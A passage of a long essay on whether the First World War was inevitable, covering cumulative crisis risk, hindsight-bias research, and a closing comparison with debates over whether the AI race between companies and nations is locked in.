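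Another difficulty is that, in Levy's own account of July 1914, Germany's military and civilian leaders believed that Russia had to look like the aggressor. On the evening of 29 July, Bethmann Hollweg refused to mobilize because Germany would not then have "public opinion with us either at home or in England". Moltke objected only slightly. Levy concludes that Germany would not have mobilized unless Russia had at least partly mobilized first.

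The same would probably have been true in 1915 or 1916, so even a determined German government couldn't simply have picked a date. It would have had to wait for, or create, a quarrel that mattered to Austria-Hungary and in which Russia mobilized first. Such a quarrel was quite possible, since Russia was becoming less willing to tell Serbia to give way. Germany would also have needed to believe, as it had in July 1914, that Britain would stay out at first.

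Meanwhile, the leadership of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, was likely to change. *The First World War* reports that most people expected Conrad to leave his post soon. The change of emperor would have mattered more, because Franz Ferdinand would have been a poor partner for a preventive war. A German general who understood this had a reason to act while Franz Joseph, who died in November 1916, was still alive. The period of greatest danger may therefore have been shorter and more dangerous than the one Levy has in mind.

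Lebow adds that if Germany had reached 1917 at peace, its leaders might have found their fears greatly exaggerated, because France and Russia had many of the same reasons not to attack that had restrained Germany. However, Russia had adopted plans in 1912 to invade both Germany and Austria-Hungary immediately if war broke out. The plans don't show that Russia intended to start a war, but they are unlikely to have reassured German officers who knew of them.

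### Britain's friends and Serbia's rifles

Relations between Britain and Germany were improving in 1914. On 15 June the two governments initialed a convention on the Baghdad Railway, which had caused friction for years. In *Détente 1914*, Otte (2013) reconstructs the plan for a secret visit to Germany that summer by Sir William Tyrrell, Grey's private secretary, which never took place. Otte argues that Britain's relations with Germany depended on its relations with Russia, and that Russia's revival after 1912 prompted the attempts to improve relations with Germany.

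Britain and Russia were also quarreling over Persia, where they had agreed on spheres of influence in 1907. In June 1914 the Russian ambassador in London reported that the British minister in Tehran had asked for a transfer because relations with the Russians were strained. In *Among the Fallodonistas*, Sharpe (2015) summarizes a talk in which Otte said Britain might not have renewed the 1907 agreement when it expired in 1915.

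So the growth of Russian power, which frightened Germany, was also weakening the Entente. This helps Lebow's case, since Germany would have felt less surrounded if it had been on good terms with Britain. But a weaker Entente could also have made Germany more willing to risk war. If Britain had let its agreement with Russia lapse, German leaders would have had more reason to expect it to stay out. A war on the continent might therefore have become more likely, and British participation less likely. It is also far from certain that the Entente would have broken up, because Britain was discussing a naval agreement with Russia that same spring.

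The Balkans might have been quieter for a few years. The wars of 1912–13 had left Serbia short of money and ammunition, and Stevenson describes it as searching desperately for rifles in the spring of 1914. Its government had good reason to avoid a war, but these shortages hadn't stopped Apis from arming the assassins. Stevenson suggests that Apis may have mistaken Franz Ferdinand for the leader of the war party in Vienna. If so, he could easily have misjudged Austria-Hungary again.

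### How the risk would have accumulated

If the risk of a great-power war had been 10 percent in each year after 1914, the chance of at least one such war would have been 41 percent over five years and 65 percent over ten.

But Lebow and Levy both expect the risk to change over time. Lebow thinks it would have faded as Germany became more cautious. If the annual risk started at 10 percent and halved every year, the cumulative risk would be about 18 percent after five years and would never reach 19 percent. Levy thinks the risk would have grown as Germany's deadline approached. As an illustration, it might have been 10 percent in 1915, 20 percent in 1916 and 30 percent in 1917, then fallen to 2 percent a year because Germany had missed its chance.

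| Yearly risk | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 10%, halving every year | 10% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, then 2% | 10% | 50% | 52% | 56% |

Two people could agree about how dangerous 1915 would have been and still disagree about whether a great war was coming, because they expect different risks in 1916 and 1917. Even the risks in the last row are far from making war inevitable. A 95 percent chance of war within three years would require a risk of about 63 percent in each year.

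A risk of 10 percent a year is high by the standards of the time. If the great powers had run that risk in each of the 44 years of peace that Mulligan counts, the chance of peace lasting that long would have been about 1 percent, compared with about 41 percent at a risk of 2 percent a year. So if the risk was 10 percent in 1914, it had probably risen fairly recently. Many historians think it had, but it might also have fallen again within a few years.

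### Six crises without a great-power war

The outcomes of the earlier crises also give some indication of the risk. Between 1905 and 1913, six crises might have led to a war between great powers but did not: two over Morocco, one over Bosnia, and three in the Balkans, over Serbia's Adriatic port, Scutari and the Serbian troops in Albania. If each had carried a 50 percent risk of a great-power war, the chance of avoiding one in all six would have been 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. With a 20 percent risk each time it would have been 26 percent, and with a 10 percent risk, 53 percent.

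So the typical crisis very probably had less than a 50 percent chance of ending in war. It is much harder to tell from the record whether the usual risk was 10 or 20 percent.

This leaves out the seventh crisis, in July 1914, which did end in war. Lebow can reasonably exclude it, because he thinks the murder made it unlike the others. But anyone who believes that July 1914 was an ordinary crisis, and that another would also have led to war, has to count it, which makes the record one war in seven crises, or about 14 percent.

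If the next three years had brought three crises, each with a 10 percent risk of a great-power war, the chance of such a war by the end of 1917 would have been 27 percent. Four crises at 14 percent each would have made it 45 percent. These figures are rough, but a chance in this range seems more defensible than a negligible risk or a near certainty.

A great war could be improbable in any one crisis and still be likely eventually. If each crisis had a 10 percent chance of leading to war, it would take seven crises for war to become more likely than not. Seven crises would have taken about ten years at the average pace of 1905–13, but a little over two at the pace of the year from November 1912, when there were three. Afflerbach could therefore be right that people had good reason to expect each crisis to pass, and Thompson that removing one catalyst only delayed the war. For both to be right,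 crises would have had to keep coming without becoming much less likely to lead to war.

All these calculations assume that each crisis carried the same risk and that how one ended had no effect on the next. Stevenson gives good reasons to doubt this. He finds that the crises came faster and faster from 1905 to 1913, each more acute than the last and leading to more military preparations. By early 1913, European armies had nearly 750,000 more men in uniform than in normal peacetime.

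The crises also affected one another through the arms race. Russia's humiliation over Bosnia encouraged it to reorganize its army in 1910, the Second Moroccan Crisis led Germany to put its army ahead of its navy, and the First Balkan War set off the army increases of 1913.

If the danger was rising, six peaceful endings are less reassuring than they look. Suppose the risk of war in the six crises was 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The chance of getting through all of them would have been about 28 percent, so the peace would not have been astonishing, yet the seventh might have carried a risk of 50 percent. But the danger may not have risen this steadily. Stevenson's pattern of worsening crises ends with the winter of 1912–13. The October 1913 crisis over Albania ended within days of the ultimatum, with no confrontation between Austria-Hungary and Russia like the one of the previous winter.

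Success in one crisis could also make the next one safer or more dangerous. The conference in London gave the powers practice in settling Balkan disputes together, which should have made later crises safer. But the success of its ultimatum in October 1913 encouraged Austria-Hungary to use threats again.

### If war had come in 1915 or 1917

Hinsley thought that a later crisis would have led to essentially the same war, which is most plausible for a war in 1915. Levy argues that the German plan made any war involving Germany a two-front war, and that the march through Belgium would have forced Britain to join, whatever the original quarrel. Moltke had rejected Jagow's request to reconsider the march through Belgium, and until 1913 nobody had studied an alternative with fewer political risks. A war over Albania or Romania in 1915 would therefore probably have begun much like the war over Serbia.

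If Germany had used its 1914 war plan in 1917, it would have faced a stronger French army and a Russian army that could reach the front much sooner. Russian troops might have been deep inside East Prussia before the Germans could finish the campaign in France. Britain would probably still have fought over Belgium, but the war could have gone very differently.

If Germany had given up the plan, the war might have been much smaller. In Lebow's scenario, Germany fights defensively on both fronts, and Britain stays neutral because Germany has not invaded Belgium. The French exhaust themselves attacking strong German positions in Alsace, while the Germans drive the Russians out of East Prussia. Germany then offers peace on the old borders, and Britain, perhaps with American help, presses France and Russia to accept.

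The first half of this is quite plausible, but the second half seems optimistic. In August 1914 France suffered terrible losses on its eastern border, and Russia lost most of an army in East Prussia, yet both kept fighting. France had been invaded and had British help, so it might have been readier to make peace in Lebow's war. But governments that have just lost a hundred thousand men often find it hard to tell their people that they are returning to the old borders.

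Britain had reasons to fight besides Belgium, and some might have weakened by 1917. *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (1914-1918-Online, 2014) concludes that British fear of the German fleet contributed heavily to the outbreak and spread of the war. Britain had effectively won the naval race by 1914, and three more years might have reduced this fear further. Still, Britain had long opposed letting any one power dominate the continent, so it might have entered the war later if Germany looked likely to crush France.

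A war without Britain could still have been long and very destructive. Stevenson expects that if the arms race had gone on, governments would have spent much more on equipment, especially fortifications and railways. France was already modernizing its fortresses around Verdun. In 1917 attackers would have met stronger defenses, and defenders could have brought up reserves more quickly by rail, so a stalemate would have been at least as likely as in 1914. But without the British Empire the war would have been less global, and the United States might have had no reason to join. Anyone who thinks the same war would have come in 1917 has to explain why Germany would still have marched through Belgium.

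## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of inevitability

Almost everyone who has estimated how likely a great war was in 1914, or would have been in 1917, knew that one broke out in August 1914. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. If this bias is strong enough, the war may seem inevitable partly because we know that it happened.

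Historians suspected that hindsight makes events look inevitable long before anyone measured the effect. Georges Florovsky wrote that looking back gives the impression that things "really could not have happened otherwise". R. H. Tawney complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by pushing the winning forces to the front and the losing ones into the background. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), quotes both and describes experiments that test whether they were right.

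### A war in Nepal with four endings

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words, taken from a history book, on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the British governor-general of India, Lord Hastings, began a campaign in November 1814 against the Gurkhas, who had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, where the enemy ran away from a determined attack. Their troops suffered from extreme heat and cold, and the officers learned to be cautious only after some sharp defeats. The passage stops before the end of the war.

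Fischhoff wanted an event obscure enough that the students would not know how it ended. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence that gave an ending as fact. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four read something false. Every student then estimated the probability of all four endings in the light of the passage. These are the average answers of English-speaking students at the Hebrew University, with 20 in each group:

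| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British actually won, but each group that had read an ending rated that ending as more likely than did the students who had read none. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three more cases: a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients. This gave him 24 comparisons, and in every one, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. He called the effect "creeping determinism" to distinguish it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen.

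Only about 2 percent of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100 percent. On average, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. In one version of the test, students who thought the British had won rated the officers' hard-earned caution 5.8, compared with 4.3 among those who had read no ending and 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. The ending students read therefore affected which facts they saw as causes, as well as how likely they thought the result had been.

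Knowing that war came in 1914 could easily lead historians to focus on Russia's railways and pay much less attention to the Baghdad Railway convention of that June. If the summer had passed peacefully, they might now treat the convention as an early sign of a long Anglo-German reconciliation.

### Trying to ignore the ending

The students in this first experiment may not have made a mistake, because an outcome can teach us something about how likely it was. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge can properly raise the estimate of their chances above 50 percent (to 60 percent, if the estimate is their share of past wins). Fischhoff doubted that his students were learning in this way, but the first experiment couldn't rule it out.

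His two follow-ups are better tests because they have a right answer. In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and then answered as they would have if they had not known it. The right answer was the probability given by students who had not been told the ending. The 80 students gave the reported ending a higher probability than those students had in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the average excess was 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not been told the ending. Those who had read an ending overestimated how likely it had looked to the others, by 8.7 points on average.

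Trying to ignore the ending reduced the original effect by only one or two points, a difference that could be due to chance. People apparently either don't notice that the outcome has changed their view or can't undo the change. Fischhoff compares looking back to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

The results for the Gurkha war were weaker in the second experiment. Students who had read of a British victory and tried to ignore it gave it a probability of 29.8 percent, almost the same as the 29.4 percent given by students who had read no ending. Students who had read of a Gurkha victory or a stalemate without a settlement gave those endings slightly lower probabilities than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error, and he was probably right, since each group had 20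 students or fewer and the effect reappeared for three of the four endings in the third experiment. Still, the Gurkha war was the only war in the set, so these experiments alone are weak evidence about how people judge wars.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon went to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results of the trips were. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. According to Bernstein (2016), participants who had thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Mao later remembered thinking it was likely. Many events that participants had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered hardly any such surprises.

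Grey may have done the same when he called the war inevitable in 1925, since he does not seem to have thought so in early 1914. But he also had a reputation to defend. The participants in Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips did not, so the study is better evidence that memory alone can produce the effect.

### How large the effect is

Later researchers have tested hindsight bias hundreds of times. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging how likely it was. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average standardized difference of d = 0.39, which means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people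 who don't.

The two reviews agree more closely than they appear to, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. Both also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, than for real events and case histories, which are closer to the question of 1914.

Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication record, they had 890 participants and found an average effect size (d) of 0.60. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a d of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons.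 FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but it studied depressive symptoms too and may belong to the same project.

One failure doesn't outweigh the hundred or so studies in the reviews. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the average published effect may be somewhat too high. The evidence suggests that the bias is real and usually modest, and can be hard to detect in some groups of people.

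A bias of this size would not make an unlikely war seem inevitable. If knowing the outcome doubled the odds a historian gave for war, as it did for Fischhoff's average student, a war that now seems 80 percent likely should have seemed about 67 percent likely, and one that now seems 95 percent likely should have seemed about 90 percent likely. These corrections matter, but a historian could accept them in full and still believe that a great war had been coming.

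The effect could be larger for historians than for students. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, explain that the more clearly people can fit what they know into a causal story, the greater the bias. A surprising outcome can also strengthen it if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Fischhoff's students had half an hour and 150 words, whereas historians of 1914 have had a century of memoirs, document collections and theories. Historians also know more about what nearly went differently, which ought to reduce the bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task changes the size of the bias, but it's hard to say whether thirty years of studying the July Crisis would increase or reduce it.

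### Inevitable but unforeseen

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three kinds. People may misremember an earlier prediction ("I said it would happen"), believe the event had to occur ("It had to happen"), or believe they could have predicted it ("I knew it would happen"). Experiments suggest that these can vary separately, although Roese and Vohs call the evidence for the division sparse.

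An event can therefore come to seem inevitable without seeming foreseeable. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) cite research in which people looking back saw the failure of Leipzig's Olympic bid as both inevitable and impossible to foresee. Many accounts of 1914 combine the same two judgments. A historian can hold that rivalries and armaments made a great war inevitable and also that it astonished nearly everyone in Europe.

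Frederick Dickinson's chapter on Japan in *An Improbable War?* describes how the outbreak of war in Europe surprised Japanese observers, who were soon calling it inevitable. Some of them may have learned something new in the meantime, for instance from the diplomatic documents that the warring governments began to publish. But each government had chosen its documents to blame the other side, so the documents probably could not have shown that peace had been impossible. Japan also joined the war within weeks, which gave its politicians a reason to call it inevitable.

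Weinrich's objection that newspaper readers in Tokyo were badly placed to foresee the war matters less here. Their first opinion may be poor evidence of how likely the war was, but the change in their opinion is still evidence about hindsight, because the same people went from surprise to believing the war had been inevitable while still having no inside view of government decisions.

The difference between the two judgments also affects how we should use later evidence. Roese and Vohs point out that knowledge gained afterwards misleads us when we use it to judge people who did not have it. Historians today can use the secret decision by Austria-Hungary's ministers on 7 July to argue that war was already likely by mid-July, but not to blame Grey for failing to be alarmed.

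### Experts who reject near misses

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Lebow asked professional observers of world politics about near misses, small changes that might have sent history in another direction, including some about the First World War. The experts who preferred simple explanations and disliked leaving questions open were the most likely to reject these near misses, especially when accepting one would have weakened a covering law they believed in. A covering law is a general rule that explains particular events, for example that states join forces against any power that grows too strong, or that nuclear weapons deter war.

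All the experts knew how the events had ended, so that knowledge can't explain this difference. It must come from something else, such as their theories or habits of thought. So when two historians disagree about whether the driver's wrong turn at Sarajevo mattered, they may be disagreeing mainly about how much to trust general explanations.

We can't tell from this which of them is right. A scholar might reject a near miss because they dislike uncertainty, or because it really would have changed nothing. Scholars who enjoy contingency can also be too easily impressed by a story about a wrong turn, and Lebow himself has a stake in this.

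### When people imagine alternatives

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work. Roese and Vohs think considering other explanations for the outcome can help. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and Blank and colleagues write that reducing it substantially usually takes great effort.

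Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to imagine in detail how a past event could have gone differently, for example how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have led to war. Experts who worked through specific alternatives came to see the actual outcome as less inevitable. But the probabilities they gave to the separate possibilities could also add up to more than 100 percent.

Suppose a historian puts the chance of peace in the summer of 1914 at 40 percent. A colleague then asks her about five ways peace might have survived. The archduke could have canceled his visit, the cars could have continued straight along the quay, Tisza could have kept opposing war, Germany could have refused to support Austria-Hungary, or the conference Grey proposed could have taken place. She gives each a 15 percent chance of being what kept the peace. Those answers add up to 75 percent, although she has learned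 nothing new about 1914.

Psychologists call this unpacking. Part of the increase may be justified, because the longer list might include routes to peace that she had forgotten. But the chances of war and peace must add up to 100 percent. If she still thinks that war was 60 percent likely, her figures add up to 135 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The same error can inflate the case for inevitability. A reader who wants to test Thompson's streetcar argument might list a war over Albania, another over Romania, a clash at the Turkish Straits, a second attempt on the archduke and a border incident that Conrad had arranged. Each is easy to picture, and if the reader gives each a 15 percent chance, war by 1917 looks 75 percent likely. Historians asked to imagine alternatives to the war would therefore also have to check that their figures for war and for peace add up to 100 percent.

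Some people are probably more prone to hindsight bias than others. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that flexible thinkers, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, resisted it better than experts with one big idea. But the flexible thinkers were also more likely to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios.

Listing alternatives is meant to make an outcome seem less inevitable, but it can have the opposite effect. Blank and colleagues note that how hard it is to think of reasons can affect people's judgments, regardless of how good the reasons are. Almost anyone can think of two ways the war might have been avoided, but someone who has to produce ten may struggle with the last few and conclude from this that the war was hard to avoid.

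In an interview with Rorotoko about *Forbidden Fruit*, Lebow describes similar results from his surveys and experiments with policymakers, historians and scholars of international relations. He found them very reluctant to accept that political events were contingent, especially when this threatened their favorite theories, yet he could easily manipulate their estimates. An estimate that changes that easily without any new facts was never very precise. A historian who says that war in 1914 was 70 percent likely might well have said 50 percent after a different set of questions.

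### If Mozart had lived

Lebow used his Mozart story, published as *If Mozart had Died at Your Age* (Lebow, 2006), to study why people find some counterfactuals believable. In the story, Mozart lived past thirty-five and the world is peaceful. Two Germans wonder what would have happened if he had died at thirty-five, as he really did, and they cannot imagine anything like our twentieth century.

Lebow then invents a critic who believes in structural causes. The critic denies that changes in art could have such large political effects and multiplies the probabilities to show that the peaceful world is extremely unlikely. Lebow replies that the story depends on "psychologic", his word for the biases that make people's estimates depart from the laws of statistics. The story is meant to be credible because it is vivid.

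In *Forbidden Fruit*, Lebow used the story in an experiment on how much vividness adds to a counterfactual's credibility. He deliberately made the premise far-fetched. This was sensible because hardly anyone starts out believing that Mozart's death led to the world wars, so readers who come to find the idea plausible are probably responding to the way he tells it.

Vivid details make a story easier to believe, although each one makes it less likely to be true. A story in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and invents a new style sounds more convincing than one in which he only lives to sixty-five, because the new style begins to explain how a composer could affect politics. Psychologists call judging the more detailed story more likely the conjunction fallacy. Anyone who writes about 1914 risks this error, because the account of the wrong turn, the stalled procession and Princip on the corner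 is one of the most vivid in modern history. Readers are more likely to remember those details than Lebow's evidence about the archduke's views and influence, which deserves more weight.

The two Germans, who live in an imagined world where Europe avoided a great war, have hindsight bias too. They can explain how the war was avoided, so they find our century absurd. A historian in their world might have written that war among the great powers was never likely after 1815, and cited Russia's retreat over Bosnia and the London conference as proof.

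### Explaining what hasn't happened yet

Imagining an outcome can change how likely it seems, even before anyone knows whether it will occur. Lee Ross and colleagues showed in 1977 that people who explain a possible event in someone's life come to think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical.

In the same year, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found a related effect in judgments about scientific experiments. People told the first result of an experiment were more confident that repeating it would give the same result than people asked only to suppose that result. Chen and colleagues also repeated this study, with 608 participants, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists the replication as successful, with an average effect size of d = 0.40.

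This second effect applies to the argument about a later war. Everyone who asks whether another crisis in 1915 or 1917 would have ended like July 1914 knows how July 1914 ended. If they reason as the participants in Slovic and Fischhoff's study did, they will overrate the chance that the next crisis would have gone the same way. This may make the streetcar argument seem stronger than it is, even to someone who has corrected for hindsight about 1914 itself.

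The first effect may help explain why so many soldiers before 1914 thought that war was coming. Moltke's staff spent years working out how a war with France and Russia would begin and what each side would do on each day of mobilization. Explaining a war in that much detail could have made it seem more likely to them, regardless of what Russia was doing. This is only a guess, and the generals also had more obvious reasons to expect war, such as the growth of the Russian army.

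### Asking historians to predict documents

Historians can't forget that the war happened, but they can still make predictions about documents they haven't read. *Predicting the Past*, by Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues (2025), proposes that historians write down what they expect unseen evidence to contain, and how confident they are, before they read it. Hindsight bias cannot affect these "retrodictions" in the usual way, because the historian commits to an answer first.

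One example is Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that the issue was effectively settled in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. There was no direct evidence for this, so the conclusion amounted to a prediction about what the archives would show. The archives later showed that the debts caused diplomatic friction for decades, and Britain has still not paid them.

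Gill and colleagues also suggest tournaments in which organizers would collect recently released documents, describe the background and ask historians to predict what the documents contain. Researchers ran similar tournaments about future events in the 1980s and 1990s and collected nearly 30,000 forecasts, which let them compare the experts' accuracy.

It would have been useful to ask historians to predict what Bethmann Hollweg said in the November 1912 speech that Röhl discovered before they read it, so that they could not adjust their predictions afterwards. A historian who thought the chancellor became willing to risk war only after Sarajevo should have expected a more cautious speech than the one Röhl found. One who thought Germany had long been ready to fight should have expected roughly what it said.

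A tournament could show which historians understand the governments of 1914 well enough to predict what those governments' papers contain, but it could not test claims about a peaceful 1917. Historians who predicted well might deserve more trust about events that never happened, although predicting a letter is easier than predicting three years of diplomacy.

### What the outbreak of war is evidence for

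Hindsight bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that the war was inevitable, but none of these experiments shows that the war was unlikely. A doctor who learns that a patient has died may exaggerate how predictable the death was, but the patient may still have been very ill.

The outbreak of war is also some evidence that war was likely. Suppose someone considers two views equally probable. On the first, a great war had an 80 percent chance of breaking out in the summer of 1914, and on the second it had a 10 percent chance. If the first view were true of 100 such summers and the second of another 100, we would expect war in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. The first view is true of 80 of the 90 summers with a war, so after learning that war broke out, the person should give that view a probability of about 89 percent.

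The result also depends on the starting probability. If the same person had initially given the first view only a 20 percent chance, the outbreak of war would raise that to about 67 percent.

This person should also revise the chance of the war itself. The two views averaged 45 percent before the outcome was known, and they average about 72 percent afterwards, when the first view gets 89 percent of the weight. This 27-point rise involves no bias, yet it is more than double the average rise in Fischhoff's first experiment. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* discusses experiments by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned new facts misremembered their earlier judgments but also made better estimates about related things. The shift that makes us misjudge the past may therefore come partly from ordinary learning.

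Historians should count the outbreak of war only once as evidence of how dangerous Europe was in 1914. Most of them learned about the war at school, long before they formed a theory of it, so their sense of the danger already takes the outbreak into account. If they then treat the outbreak as new support for that sense, they are counting it twice.

The calculation also assumes that each view would have given war the stated chance whatever happened later. A theory built after 1918 to explain the war will naturally give it a high probability, but it earns little credit for this if its author would have built a different theory to explain a peaceful summer. Explanations that contemporaries offered before the war are less open to this objection, as are theories that also account for crises that ended peacefully.

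Even with these precautions, the outbreak of war does little to settle the argument between Lebow and Thompson. Both think that war became much more likely once the archduke was dead. Suppose that after the murder Thompson's view gives war an 80 percent chance and Lebow's gives it 60. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely to be right would, after learning that war broke out, give Thompson's only a 57 percent chance. They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the murder, and the war that followed it provides almost no evidence about that.

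The outbreak of war counts most heavily against the view that war was still very unlikely on 29 June, the day after the murder. If that view gave war a 5 percent chance and a rival view gave it 80 percent, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should, after the outbreak, think the rival view 94 percent likely. Defenders of the improbability thesis can avoid most of this problem by applying the low estimate only to the period before the murder, as Williamson does. But Afflerbach relies on how calm people were after Sarajevo, so he has more to explain.

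## Is the AI race locked in? What the 1914 dispute supports

As with 1914, people disagree about whether anyone can still change the outcome of the artificial intelligence (AI) race, but nobody knows that outcome yet. Several companies, most of them American, are competing to build the most capable AI, and many politicians describe a race between the United States and China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Many expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would far surpass even those people.

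The AI race is locked in if no choice still open to the companies and governments in it would change its result. People who call the race unstoppable may mean this, but they may instead mean that companies and countries must race, or that no single one of them could slow the race down. These claims need different evidence. For instance, a government could be free to drop out and still be unable to slow anyone else.

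### Why some people think their side must race

President Trump has made the case for racing with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes similar views in the industry. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones.

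The best argument for this view is that the first country to have superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, or grow its economy so quickly that they never caught up. If the United States stopped, China could build it first, and many Americans would consider that worse than the dangers of building it themselves. So even someone who fears AI can conclude that their own side should hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

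Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. Spies might steal the winner's methods and end its lead within months. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose a race it had helped to start, and that hurrying makes people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country wins.

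Even if the argument that the United States must race is right, it is advice, and it assumes that the country could choose not to. It would show that the race is inevitable only if leaders were certain to find the reasons for racing so strong that they all acted on them. Austria-Hungary's ministers also thought they had to act in July 1914, but Tisza, who sat in the same meetings, held out against them for a week.

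### Avalanches, and when one actor matters

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives a better reason to think that individual choices matter little. People usually divide the risks of AI into misuse, when someone deliberately uses it to do harm, and accidents, when a system does something its makers didn't intend. The paper adds structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people compete.

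Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the First World War. On a prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize, and to mobilize completely or not at all. The railways may therefore have helped cause the war and make it larger, even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered. Russia's new lines in Poland might have been an even better example, since they alarmed German generals long before anyone mobilized.

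They argue that in many situations, changing what one person or organization does would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, asking why the slope had become so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the slide.

A 2018 crash shows how this can work with AI. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jerky ride would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering cutting their unit. A more careful engineer might have left the brake on, but everyone else would still have faced the same pressure.

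The avalanche image has the same weakness as the streetcar argument about 1914, because both assume that another trigger would soon have come along. That is true on some slopes, but if triggers are rare, the snow may melt first. Levy and Mulligan's work on Franz Ferdinand suggests that one person's presence could change the risk of war a good deal, at least for one summer.

Whether one actor matters depends partly on how many others could produce the same result. A refusal in Vienna, Berlin or St Petersburg would have prevented war in the summer of 1914, but it takes only one company to build dangerous AI. Suppose five companies could build it, and each has an even chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is about 3 percent. If one promises to hold back and does, the chance rises only to about 6 percent.

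This is the strongest reason to believe that no single actor can slow the race, but it applies much better to companies than to governments. Most of the leading companies are American, so one government could slow several of them at once. Competition from China would then limit how long it could do so. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A government willing to give up that whole lead could therefore delay its companies by several months, perhaps a year, without falling behind.

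The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks that is far too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an agreement with China. So the claim that no single actor can slow the race is too strong for a delay of a few months but plausible for a delay of ten years. The group still wants the United States to act first by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate.

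### Predicting the ending without the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods will cause human extinction. They don't claim to know when or how. They answer people who find such confidence absurd by saying that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. An ordinary chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program, but can predict losing to it.

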